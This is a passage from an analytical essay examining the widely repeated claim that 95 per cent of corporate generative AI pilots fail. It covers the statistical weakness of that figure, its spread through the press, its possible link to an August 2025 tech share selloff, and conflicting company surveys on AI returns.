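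Suppose the sample contained 30 internal builds, two of which reached deployment, and ten partnerships, four of which did. Partnerships would make up 67 per cent of the deployments. Their success rate would be 40 per cent, against about 7 per cent for internal builds, and the overall rate would be 15 per cent. The contradiction with the low figures elsewhere would mostly disappear, but partnerships would be six times as likely to succeed, so the report's statement that they are twice as likely would be wrong.

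Whichever reading is correct, the comparison only weakly supports the advice to buy, as Challapally and colleagues acknowledge in a note beside the table. Companies that choose outside partners may be better at procurement or have different technical staff, so they might have done better with either method.

### How precise the figure could be

The MIT NANDA report states that confidence intervals were calculated by bootstrap resampling "where applicable". This method draws many new samples at random from the answers already collected and measures how much the result varies between them. The report gives no interval for any figure, so readers have to guess the sample size and calculate their own.

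If the 5 per cent comes from the 52 interviews, it stands for two or three organisations, because 5 per cent of 52 is 2.6. Two successes would mean 50 failures, a rate of 96.2 per cent. The usual formula for an interval works badly so close to 100 per cent and here gives a range of 91 to 101 per cent. An *exact* interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit for the success rate *p* is the value at which two or fewer successes in 52 would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

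(1 − *p*)⁵² + 52*p*(1 − *p*)⁵¹ + 1,326*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.025

The upper limit for the success rate is 13.2 per cent. The lower limit, at which two or more successes would be just as unlikely, is 0.5 per cent. The exact interval for the failure rate is therefore 86.8 to 99.5 per cent. With three successes and 49 failures, it would be about 84 to 99 per cent. If the figure instead came from all 205 interviews and survey answers, and each represented a different organisation, the interval would narrow to roughly 91 to 98 per cent.

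None of these intervals comes near 75 per cent, so sampling error alone can't explain the gap between the result for all organisations and the result for those that ran pilots. The choice of denominator therefore affects the figure more than sampling error does.

Chance has a large effect on the figure for organisations that ran pilots, because the numbers are small. Twenty per cent is about ten of the 52 organisations, or about 31 of the 153 survey respondents. A quarter of ten or 31 is not a whole number, so the calculation can use 12 and 32, which are close enough.

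| Organisations that ran a pilot | Successes | Success rate | Exact 95% interval | Failure rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 5% to 57% | 43% to 95% |
| 32 | 8 | 25% | 11% to 43% | 57% to 89% |

Some critics have put a rough margin of 15 points on the 25 per cent, giving a range of 10 to 40 per cent. That margin is about right for 32 organisations but much too narrow for 12. The same critics prefer a failure rate in the low 80s for organisations that ran pilots. The intervals for both sample sizes include the low 80s, but they also include 60 per cent, and the chart implies 75. Someone might reasonably choose a figure above 75 if they suspect that successful firms were keener to talk, but that would be a judgement about the sample, since the data don't favour a higher figure.

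All of these intervals assume random sampling, which the MIT NANDA report did not use. The true uncertainty is larger than any of them suggests, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the published material.

Next to the chart, the report describes its figures as "directionally accurate" because they come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting. Werbach replied that this description makes no sense for the specific factual claim that 95 per cent of organisations get zero return. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring companies' AI use from software usage data, cites the 95 per cent as directional evidence of a consensus about failure, not as a precise estimate.

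The conclusion depends on which organisations are counted. The interviews do suggest that few organisations of this kind had a task-specific tool with marked results by mid-2025. But if only a dozen of them ran a pilot, the interval for that group includes success rates above half, so it is unclear whether most organisations that ran a pilot failed.

### The authors' interest in agents

Challapally and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is that most generative AI systems don't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time, rather than model quality or regulation. They recommend agents with lasting memory and name three frameworks that support them: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data; Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol; and NANDA.

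All four authors had some connection with NANDA or with AI agents. Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor, founded the project. Chris Pease was on its founding team, according to TDE's *The Rise of the Agentic Economy* (2025). By 2026 he was running the foundation whose flagship project is NANDA, according to the speakers' page for *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026). Aditya Challapally, the lead author, contributed research to NANDA and worked at Microsoft (on AI agents, according to Wiblin). Pradyumna Chari worked on NANDA with Raskar at MIT. Chari is both an author of the NANDA report and the only reviewer it names.

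The acknowledgements explain what NANDA builds, but the report does not state that its authors stood to benefit from their own recommendation. NANDA's software is open source, and even without sales the project needs people to adopt and fund it. The associated research at MIT has since sought sponsors at $50,000 per research theme, according to MIT Media Lab's *Nanda*.

Raynovich wondered whether the report was "stealth guerrilla marketing". Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, wrote more cautiously that NANDA might have an incentive to suggest that current methods don't work and that agents using its own protocol would, but that nothing indicated it had skewed its results. Such an incentive is a reason to ask for the data, but it can't show that the report misrepresents what the interviewees said.

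The recommendation has a weakness, whatever the motives behind it. In July 2025, the month of the NANDA report, *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposed an index that would let agents discover, identify and authenticate one another across the internet. The index might help a purchasing agent find a supplier's agent and check that it is genuine, but it would not fix the kind of failure the interviewees complained about, such as a contract-drafting tool that doesn't remember a lawyer's corrections.

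The MIT NANDA report's own survey doesn't clearly support its diagnosis either. Executives and users rated obstacles to wider use by how often they encountered them. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second. The report attributes the quality concerns to missing context and memory. That may be correct, but a respondent who complained about quality could have meant that the model got things wrong.

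Some of the critics' evidence is no better. Raynovich compared the 95 per cent figure with his firm's database of more than 130 company case studies, all of which reported gains, and concluded that 95 per cent of companies can't be failing if some of the world's largest have succeeded. But 130 successes are compatible with thousands of failures, and he acknowledged that the database is biased because his firm looks for successes. He also complained that a chart scoring industries from Energy to Media doesn't explain its numbers, but the report's text describes them as an index of market disruption from 0 to 5. It doesn't give the component scores needed to check the index. A zero for energy means no market disruption, not that energy companies gained nothing from AI.

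### What the interviews support

Challapally and colleagues disclose many of these weaknesses. They warn that organisations willing to discuss AI may be unusually experimental or unusually cautious, that the sample may not represent all regions or kinds of company, and that organisations measured success differently. They also say that other operational improvements and changes in the economy made returns harder to measure. Most of these warnings are on page 24, while the zero-return claim appears without qualification in the first sentence of the executive summary.

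The interviews are more useful as a description of how people in these organisations worked. They clearly show that employees used AI whether or not their company had bought it. About 40 per cent of companies had paid for an official subscription to a language model, but workers at over 90 per cent of companies reported regularly using personal tools for their jobs, often without the IT department's knowledge or approval. Some used them several times a day. In the insurer example, handlers would be pasting letters into their own ChatGPT accounts while the official claims system was still in its pilot.

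That figure needs the same care as the 95 per cent. It is a share of companies, and a company could count because of a few keen users. The accompanying chart turns it into a share of employees, with the label "Employees who use LLMs regularly, 90%" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). A few pages later the report says that just over 40 per cent of knowledge workers use AI tools personally. The summary of Wiblin's episode makes the same mistake in AI's favour, saying that over 90 per cent of *staff* use such tools. The report also gives no measurement to support its statement that personal tools often give a better return than official projects. People who pay $20 a month for a tool and keep using it presumably find it useful, but that doesn't establish how much more they produce.

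One interviewee, a corporate lawyer, still drafted with ChatGPT although her firm had spent $50,000 on contract-analysis software, because the software gave summaries she couldn't adjust. She wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, since it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had corrected. Other buyers said that vendors didn't understand their approval procedures, or that nobody would use a tool that didn't connect to existing systems. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70 per cent of users preferred AI to a junior colleague, but 90 per cent preferred the human for projects lasting several weeks.

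These answers date from the first half of 2025, when memory in ChatGPT was still a test feature, so the complaint about forgetting may now be more out of date than the complaint about fit. A later survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), gives some support to the complaint about fit. It associates the best results with companies that redesigned their workflows around AI instead of inserting it into existing ones, and describes most organisations as still trying to turn individual productivity into financial impact. Helping companies redesign their work is part of McKinsey's consulting business. Its remedy also differs from that of the NANDA report, which advises companies to choose tools that adapt to the way people already work.

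In the NANDA interviews, some organisations also reported impressive gains, which people who quote the 95 per cent figure rarely mention. The most successful reported saving between $2 million and $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, and cutting their spending on outside creative agencies by 30 per cent. The interviews were anonymous, and the report doesn't specify how many organisations reported these savings or what they would have spent on outsourcing without AI.

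## How the 95 per cent figure spread

The NANDA report is dated July 2025 but reached a wide audience only on Monday 18 August. Estrada (2025) wrote about it that morning in *MIT report*, published in a *Fortune* newsletter for people in corporate finance. According to her headline, 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. In the text, she wrote that about 5 per cent of pilots "achieve rapid revenue acceleration", but none of the report's own versions of the figure uses that test of success. A pilot that saved a company millions by ending an outsourcing contract would fail it, because cutting costs doesn't raise revenue.

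The Register, a technology news site, covered the report the same day in *GenAI FOMO has spurred businesses to light nearly $40 billion on fire* (2025). Within three days, people were linking the report to a global fall in technology shares.

### The fall in technology shares

US share trading opens at 9:30, so investors had more than two hours to read Estrada's article before they could act on it. They barely reacted on Monday, when technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose by 0.1 per cent on average. Shares fell later, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell most. The closing figures below come from Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2025), CNN (2025), and Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 8/19/2025* (2025) and *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 8/20/2025* (2025).

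| Day | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18 August | flat | flat | *Fortune* and The Register report the 95 per cent figure |
| Tuesday 19 August | −1.5% | −0.6% | *Fortune* publishes a second article on the report |
| Wednesday 20 August | −0.7% | −0.2% | The *Wall Street Journal* reports a hiring freeze at Meta |
| Thursday 21 August | −0.3% | −0.4% | Walmart's profit disappoints; central bankers play down a rate cut |
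| Friday 22 August | +1.9% | +1.5% | The chair of the US Federal Reserve hints at a rate cut |

Some companies' shares fell far more than the averages. *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025) reports that on Tuesday the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5 per cent, its rival AMD 5.4 per cent and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, 9.4 per cent. The selling spread to Asia, where the Japanese technology investor SoftBank lost more than 7 per cent. The S&P 500 fell by as much as 1.1 per cent on Wednesday morning but recovered most of that by the close. Nvidia fell by nearly 4 per cent that morning but finished the day almost unchanged.

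Some people in the market linked the selloff in technology stocks to the NANDA report. The Associated Press's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025) reported that Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at UBS Global Wealth Management, called it one possible contributor. According to Tairov, a trader close to a large technology fund told the *Financial Times*, "This story scares people". Nolan (2025) wrote in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* that the report appeared to have sparked the selloff "in part".

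The Altman in that title is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Over dinner with reporters late in the previous week, he had compared the excitement about AI to the dotcom boom of the 1990s and warned that some investors would get "very burnt". Kahn thought traders had read this too broadly, because Altman was talking about private startups, not the companies whose shares they owned. But Nusca quotes Altman agreeing that "investors as a whole" were overexcited. Altman spoke before the weekend, and if either his remark or Estrada's article frightened investors, it is odd that they waited until Tuesday to sell.

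News of the hiring freeze at Meta, the owner of Facebook, came too late to explain Tuesday's fall in share prices. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the freeze on Wednesday 20 August, according to Oninvest's *Meta has lost 4% since the beginning of the week*. The *Journal*'s article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, already mentions that week's selloff and attributes part of it to worry about the cost of AI. On 18 August, the day of Estrada's article, a Morgan Stanley note cited by the *Journal* had warned that the shares Meta and Google were giving AI researchers could leave less money for shareholders. News of the freeze may have prolonged the falls, as may a *New York Times* report, out by early Wednesday, that some of Meta's AI staff might lose their jobs.

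*Weekly Wrap* explains Tuesday's trading without mentioning the NANDA report. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, was due to speak on Friday at a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and investors moved into safer shares beforehand. Tuesday's gains and losses fit this explanation. Seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, led by property companies, and the average company in the index gained 0.4 per cent, counting large and small companies equally. Bitcoin, whose value doesn't depend on whether companies profit from AI, fell 2.7 per cent. But traders barely changed their estimate of the chance of a September interest rate cut, which was 83 per cent on Monday and 82 per cent on Wednesday. If the speech was the cause, investors must have sold out of caution before it, which is plausible but no easier to prove than that they sold out of fear of the report.

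High prices alone might have been enough to cause the falls in AI shares. Before Tuesday, Nvidia's shares had risen 35.5 per cent that year, and Palantir's had more than doubled. *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking*, a later version of the Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, says the "larger factor" may be that such shares had become too expensive.

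To isolate the report's effect, somebody would have to find shares that it should have hurt but that the other possible causes should not have. Palantir doesn't meet that test. It sells AI software to companies and fell the most, but investors worried about high prices would also have sold it first. Because the possible causes would have led to much the same falls, and there is only one such week to study, nobody can work out how much of the selling the report caused. It probably caused some, because people in the market said so at the time.

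The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, was less careful. That week it introduced the report as a study "credited with wiping a trillion dollars" off the value of AI shares. But by Friday's close, after Powell's speech, an index of chipmakers' shares was back where it had started the week.

### Fortune's sample sizes

According to Estrada, the researchers had interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 AI deployments that companies had made public. The NANDA report reports interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, so only the number of deployments matches. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. Estrada interviewed the lead author, Challapally, who may have supplied the numbers. They could also have come from an earlier draft or be a mistake.

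Two writers are very unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently, so the wrong numbers show where later articles got their information. Tom's Hardware's *95% of generative AI implementations in enterprise 'have no measurable impact'* gives the wrong numbers, 150 and 350, and credits *Fortune*. Silicon Canals repeats them and credits Tom's Hardware. They also appear in Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues*, and Eberly (2025) passed them on to chief information officers in *MIT Finds GenAI Projects Fail ROI in 95% of Companies*. The business school INSEAD repeated them in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation*.

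*Fortune*'s own articles gave different numbers. On 19 August, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gave the correct 52 and 153. According to a note under the article, the magazine used generative AI for the first draft and an editor checked the facts. Two days later Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, promised to look at "what the report actually says" but again gave 150 and 350. Estrada's article still had the wrong numbers in June 2026.

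Estrada's article contained a second error that others copied. She wrote that tools from outside vendors succeeded about 67 per cent of the time and internal builds "only one-third as often", which would be about 22 per cent. The NANDA report gives 33 per cent for internal builds, or half as often. Kahn repeated "one-third as often". Sista AI, a consultancy, puts the success rate of internal builds at "22 to 33%", apparently combining the two figures.

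A writer who gives the wrong sample sizes may still have read the NANDA report and copied a summary of its method from elsewhere. That is hard to believe in some cases, such as Sims's *MIT report says 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits*, which gives 150 and 350 and also says that almost no AI *startups* had achieved measurable gains. The report is about organisations that use AI, and Challapally used young startups as his example of success when he spoke to Estrada. Correct sample sizes are weak evidence that a writer read the report, since anyone could have copied them from The Register.

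The error made the evidence look better than it was. It raised the number of interviews and survey answers from 205 to 500. It also replaced "senior leaders", who had filled in a form at a conference, with "employees", as if the researchers had surveyed ordinary staff about the tools they used.

### Access to the report and MIT's position

The original report was hard to get. According to Wiblin, the link people were given led to a Google form that asked for personal details and how the reader planned to use the "agentic web", the network of AI agents that NANDA wants to build. The link still led there when he recorded his episode in February 2026. Werbach, the Wharton professor who called for a retraction, eventually found a copy attached to someone else's LinkedIn post. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he allowed that it might be a hoax.

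Wiblin goes further and says that the report wasn't publicly available anywhere when Estrada's article spread, which seems to be wrong. The Register linked to a PDF on the same day, and Internet Archive copies show that the report was on MIT's website from 18 August to 16 September. A determined journalist could have found it on the first morning. But the official link led to a form, so a journalist in a hurry would have found *Fortune*'s summary easier to reach.

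For an investigation published in January 2026, Azhar and Petrovic wrote to the two MIT researchers among the authors, Raskar and Chari, and got no reply. They then wrote to MIT. Tod Machover, faculty director of the Media Lab, answered that individual researchers had produced "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" and had posted it briefly to invite feedback. He added that the NANDA group now worked within an independent non-profit foundation.

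Researchers often post drafts for comment, but they don't usually promote them in the business press at the same time. Challapally's interview with Estrada appeared on the day the report went up. The document carried no logo but MIT's, and some people who received it did not think it looked like a draft.

Azhar and Petrovic also asked whether it was correct to call the report MIT research. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, who runs MIT's media relations, replied on behalf of the university's provost and its vice president for research. She confirmed that MIT investigators had been involved, and called the report "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work" that, as far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted for review. "Unpublished" here has the academic sense that no journal had accepted the report, although it had been on a university's website for four weeks and had spread around the world. MIT neither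 endorsed nor disputed the 95 per cent figure.

### A paper that flattered AI

Three months before Estrada's article, MIT had responded much more firmly to another widely quoted, unreviewed study, this one with results very favourable to AI. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted a paper reporting that scientists in a large company's materials laboratory discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents when they used an AI tool. Economists and journalists treated it as some of the best evidence that AI could speed up science.

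On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says that, after a confidential review, the university had asked the preprint archive to mark the paper as withdrawn and had contacted the journal considering it. The author was no longer at MIT. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns with the university. They made a public statement because the paper, though unpublished, was affecting "discussions and projections" about AI and science.

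MIT doubted whether Toner-Rodgers's data could be trusted at all, but nobody has produced evidence that the NANDA interviews didn't happen. A university has good reason to treat suspected misconduct more severely than a badly argued report. But MIT also cited the prominence of Toner-Rodgers's paper as a reason to speak publicly, and by the end of August 2025 the 95 per cent figure was prominent too. MIT could have posted a short note on the NANDA report's status without accusing anyone. Instead the PDF disappeared from its website, and copies with the logo continued to circulate.

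To news readers, the Toner-Rodgers paper and the NANDA report had looked much alike. Each had a striking number and MIT's name, and neither had been peer reviewed. The retreat from the first did not make reporters noticeably more cautious about the second. *MIT paper states fewer than one-in-ten firms see return on AI investment*, on a British consulting-industry site, recounts the Toner-Rodgers affair and then presents the NANDA report as MIT's next piece of work.

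### The figure's return in 2026

By the summer of 2026 anyone who searched for the figure could find Werbach's criticism, the emails from MIT and Wiblin's episode. Even so, on 28 July James (2026), in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*, put it in a headline as news again on the website Space Daily. The article is more careful than most from the previous August. It gives the correct sample sizes and warns that the findings are preliminary, unreviewed and partly self-reported, but the headline includes none of this. James links to a PDF of the report on a vendor's website, and the file name still marks it as version 0.1. The link to Estrada's article ends in a tag that identifies ChatGPT as its source, so somebody had apparently found the article with the chatbot's help.

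The next day a Russian technology site published *ИИ принёс бизнесу меньше денег, чем ожидали* ("AI brought business less money than expected") (Darth Sahara, 2026), which names a website called Let's Data Science as its source. At about the same time the Ukrainian site Gagadget published *Звіт MIT NANDA* ("The MIT NANDA report") (Дорошенко), along with versions in Russian, German, Spanish and Polish. On 31 July InternetUA published *Дослідження MIT виявило неочікувану сторону ШІ* ("MIT research revealed an unexpected side of AI") (2026), which reported that 95 per cent of companies in the sample had seen no noticeable effect on their finances *or their efficiency*. The NANDA report doesn't support the claim about efficiency, since it credits chatbots with making individual workers more productive.

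Several of these writers gave the correct sample sizes and pointed out that the findings applied only to the organisations studied. But the findings were no longer current, because the interviews were by then 13 to 18 months old and covered tools that companies had mostly chosen in 2024 or early 2025.

On 21 September Zava published his failed attempt to reconstruct the 95 per cent figure, and predicted that someone would soon change a decision by quoting the figure in a budget meeting. Within weeks the site Auton AI News had used it twice. *AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration* (Blake, 2026), published on 7 October, attributed the 95 per cent mainly to poor integration and inconsistent data. *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026), published on 2 November, attributed it to "organisational failures" instead. The October headline applied the figure to pilots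 of AI agents, although Challapally and colleagues had recommended agents as the remedy for the failures they described.

### Why people kept repeating it

Toby Stuart, a professor at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley, has used the 95 per cent figure as an example of how prestige can turn a weak claim into an accepted truth. Most readers can't check a study, so they judge it by who produced it, which is usually sensible. That failed here because MIT was less involved than readers assumed. Two of the four authors worked there, and no journal or department had vouched for the result. The source also came to sound more prestigious as the figure was repeated. *Beware the AI Experimentation Trap*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, attributes the figure to the MIT Media Lab in its abstract, although the report never uses that name. The figure may represent two or three companies, but an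 executive who quotes the article can cite both Harvard and MIT in support of it.

Kahn offers some evidence that the name mattered, although he interprets it differently. He notes that the consulting firm Capgemini reported in 2023 that 88 per cent of AI pilots never reached production, and the report didn't hurt share prices. He concludes that by August 2025 investors were looking for reasons to sell. Both explanations could be right, and one comparison isn't enough to tell them apart. The mood had certainly changed. Morrow (2025), in *The AI vibe shift is upon us*, listed a series of stumbles by AI companies that month, and Lichtenberg mentioned the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.

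The number was also easy to remember and pass on. Readers can understand "ninety-five per cent fail" without the explanation that "a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool reported a marked effect" requires. It was also simple enough to attach to almost any noun, and in a little over a year writers applied it to pilots, companies, projects, startups and agents. The *Harvard Business Review* abstract applied it to "investments", which a reader could take to mean 95 per cent of the money.

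Journalists can easily leave out caveats when they report preliminary research, even in fields where the stakes are obvious. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (Fleerackers et al., 2021) examined online news stories about early pandemic studies that had not been peer reviewed. Only about half the stories gave any sign that the research was uncertain, for instance by calling it preliminary or unreviewed. Those reporters were working in an emergency, often with specialist knowledge of medicine, so the result may not apply to business news. But Estrada's *Fortune* article didn't include the NANDA report's warnings, so a business reporter who had read only that article could not have passed them on.

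Companies that sell help with AI had a commercial reason to keep repeating the figure. Sista AI, the consultancy with the "22 to 33%" figure, advertises advisory work "built around exactly this data" and assures readers that the research is "not a survey of opinions". DSE-Experts' *95% of Enterprise AI Projects Fail. The 5% Do This* offers the method that the successful 5 per cent supposedly follow, on a website that sells AI consulting. The interviews included only two or three successes, which may be too few to reveal a method.

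A high failure rate for AI projects suits these sellers, provided the fault lies with the customer and not the technology, and Estrada and most later writers told the story that way. Sceptics quoted the same number as proof that AI was overrated. The two sides disagreed about what the 95 per cent meant, but neither had much to gain from asking whether it was true.

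## Company surveys that report low returns and high returns

Surveys much larger than the NANDA study also disagreed widely with one another. In the summer of 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey questioned 1,993 people about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 6 per cent of them credited AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's earnings and called its value "significant". In the same weeks, the Wharton business school and the marketing consultancy GBK Collective questioned 801 senior decision-makers at large US companies. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reported that 74 per cent had seen a positive return on generative AI.

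Both results could be right. If the insurer earns $12 million a year, the $300,000 net gain from its claims system is 2.5 per cent of its earnings. An executive could truthfully report a positive return to Wharton and only a small effect on earnings to McKinsey, which would leave the company out of the 6 per cent. If the insurer had also tried and dropped two other systems, it would count as a company that abandons most of its AI projects.

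Other surveys from around that time used other tests. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) gives chief executives' answers about revenue and costs. Gartner (2026) asked managers of computer infrastructure whether their uses of AI had succeeded, and S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) contains a widely quoted figure on abandoned projects. Two companies that sell AI products also commissioned surveys. Google published its results in *The ROI of AI 2025* (Google Cloud, 2025), and the data-software company Snowflake (2026) announced an even higher success rate the following March.

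| Test | Survey | Respondents and dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect on earnings | Singla and colleagues, for McKinsey | 1,993 people at all job levels, 105 countries; June–July 2025 | 39% report some effect; about 6% a large one |
| Any effect on earnings | McKinsey, 2026 edition | 1,719 people at all job levels, 97 countries; May–June 2026 | 37% report some effect; about 6% a large one |
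| Higher revenue or lower costs | PwC | 4,454 chief executives, 95 countries; September–November 2025 | 12% report both, 33% one, 56% neither |
| Expectations met | Gartner | 782 infrastructure leaders; November–December 2025 | 28% of uses fully succeed; 20% fail outright |
| Positive return | Korst and Puntoni, for Wharton | 801 senior decision-makers at large US firms; June–July 2025 | 74% positive; 3% negative |
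| Positive return | Google Cloud | 3,466 senior leaders at firms with generative AI in production; April–June 2025 | 74% see a return on at least one use |
| Positive return | Snowflake | 2,050 people who influence AI purchases; August–September 2025 | 92% of early adopters |
| Projects abandoned | S&P Global | 1,006 IT and business professionals, North America and Europe; October–November 2024 | 42% of firms abandoned most projects |

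### Small changes in the question

The S&P Global survey alone could support both an optimistic and a pessimistic headline. Seventy-six per cent of organisations said generative AI had helped them towards their goals for revenue growth, and 74 per cent said the same about managing costs. Yet 46 per cent of those using it said it had not had a "strong positive impact" on any of seven goals, including those two. Much of the difference comes from the word "strong", because the 46 per cent can include organisations that generative AI helped only modestly.

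In 2025 McKinsey asked about the benefits of individual uses of AI, then combined the answers for each department. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in marketing and sales, 67 per cent reported higher revenue from it. In 2026 McKinsey asked directly about each department, and the share fell to 37 per cent. Some of that fall could be real, but the share reporting any effect on the whole organisation's earnings barely moved. The change in the question is a more likely explanation, since more people can name one AI application that brought in sales than can say the whole department sold more because of AI.

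Wharton asked about the return on generative AI "to date", but counted more than financial gains as a return. The 35 per cent who chose the top answer, "significantly positive", could have meant either clear financial returns or "major operational improvements". A company that answers customers' letters in a day instead of a week has improved its operations, even if it has earned nothing from doing so. Another 39 per cent chose a weaker positive answer, 9 per cent were neutral and 12 per cent said that it was too early to tell.

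A more basic problem with Google's survey is that it's unclear whether its 74 per cent figure counts only executives who already had a return. The printed question is "In what timeframe do you expect gen AI to deliver return on investment", and it covers several areas of the business. Google Cloud describes the 74 per cent in one place as executives who *see* a return on at least one use, and in another as executives who report a return within the first year. An executive who expected a return within a year but had none yet would fit only the second description. The answer options would show which description is right, but the report doesn't print them.

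A more specific question in the same survey produced a lower number. Of the 3,466 executives, 1,387 (40 per cent) said generative AI had increased their company's revenue. Entrepreneur's *This Is How Senior Leaders Are Using AI at Work* highlighted this figure, which is close to the 39 per cent in McKinsey's 2025 survey who reported any effect on earnings. The questions differ, since revenue can rise without earnings, but a seller of AI and a consulting firm got similar results when they asked about money.

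PwC asked about revenue and costs separately, which makes its results easy to misread. TechCentral.ie's *PwC* (2026) reports that three in ten chief executives had seen higher revenue and a quarter had seen lower costs. Its headline, that most see no return, is a fair summary of the 56 per cent with neither benefit. Computing's *Corporate leaders question returns from heavy AI spending, research* reports that 12 per cent had both benefits and "a further 26%" had lower costs alone. But the 26 per cent must include the 12 per cent who had both, because otherwise only about 6 per cent would be left with higher revenue alone, making 18 per cent with higher revenue in total rather than three in ten.

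PwC's survey answers don't show which companies profited from AI, even when read correctly. Computing also reports that almost as many chief executives saw their costs rise as saw them fall. If AI brings a company $2 million in new revenue but adds $3 million to its costs, its chief executive can report a revenue benefit even though the company is $1 million worse off.

### Gartner's missing middle

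Gartner's 2026 figures come from a survey about the success of AI in use, whereas its figures on abandoned projects are forecasts. The respondents ran IT infrastructure and operations, which keeps a company's servers, networks and internal systems working. They reported that 28 per cent of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, and that 20 per cent failed outright. That leaves 52 per cent in between. The press release omits this group, the largest of the three, and its title uses the word "stall" to describe AI projects.

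A use that fell in the middle might have lost a little money, broken even or made a good profit that was smaller than its manager had promised. If the insurer's claims director had promised savings of $600,000, the system that saved $500,000 would have missed expectations despite returning 150 per cent. Melanie Freeze, the Gartner researcher interviewed in the release, said that many leaders with failed projects had "expected too much, too fast". The 28 per cent therefore depends on what managers expected as well as what the AI did.

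PC Gamer's *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30%* implies that the other 72 per cent were not. The article gives the failure rate of one in five but omits the 52 per cent in the middle group. A project can miss its target and still be worth the investment, and Gartner's release doesn't report how many projects in that group were worth what they cost.

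Gartner could have written a positive headline from the same answers, because 77 per cent of the leaders had at least one success. Fifty-seven per cent had at least one failure. Both figures can be higher than the rates for individual uses because a leader who tries several uses has several chances of each result. Suppose every leader had four uses of AI, and each use independently had a 28 per cent chance of full success and a 20 per cent chance of failure. Then 1 − 0.72⁴, or 73 per cent, of leaders would have at least one success, and 1 − 0.80⁴, or 59 per cent, would have at least one failure. Both are close to what Gartner found. Google's 74 per cent also counts anyone with a return on *at least one* use, so it could be consistent with a low success rate for each use.

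### Abandoned projects and lost money

S&P Global asked respondents to estimate what percentage of AI proofs of concept their organisation abandoned before production. The average answer was 46 per cent. Forty-two per cent of companies abandoned most of their projects, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. The report calls these "project failure rates", but doesn't give the cost of the abandoned projects or the earnings of the surviving ones.

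Suppose a company runs ten pilots at $50,000 each, $500,000 in total. It drops eight, and the other two earn $1 million each. Eighty per cent of the pilots "fail", yet the programme brings in $2 million, four times its cost. A second company spends the same amount on ten pilots and puts them all into production, but each earns only $30,000, so it loses $200,000.

The first company did well because its pilots were cheap. With the same two successes, it would only have broken even if each pilot had cost $200,000, and it would have lost $1 million at $300,000 each. A high abandonment rate is therefore reassuring only if a company stops its weak projects before spending much on them. S&P Global has some evidence that companies could have avoided part of the waste. Among organisations with below-average abandonment, 54 per cent considered whether they had the necessary data when choosing projects,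 compared with 42 per cent of those with above-average abandonment.

The rise from 17 to 42 per cent may exaggerate how much companies changed, because it counts only companies that abandoned most of their AI projects. If every company dropped 48 per cent of its projects one year and 52 per cent the next, the average would rise by four points, but the share of companies abandoning most projects would go from zero to 100 per cent. S&P Global (2025) describes the increase as a break from an earlier downward trend, so something had probably changed. The average also gives a company with two projects the same weight as one with 200, so it isn't the share of all AI projects that companies abandoned.

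Journalists also assigned the figure to the wrong year. S&P Global collected the answers behind the 42 per cent in October and November 2024, and those behind the earlier 17 per cent in late 2023, so the 42 per cent doesn't cover projects that companies abandoned in 2025. S&P Global's analyst published the results in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025), dated 13 January 2025. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025), a *Fortune* article from June, nevertheless compared 17 per cent in 2024 with 42 per cent "so far this year", and CIO Dive likewise reported more failures "this year".

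### What respondents could know

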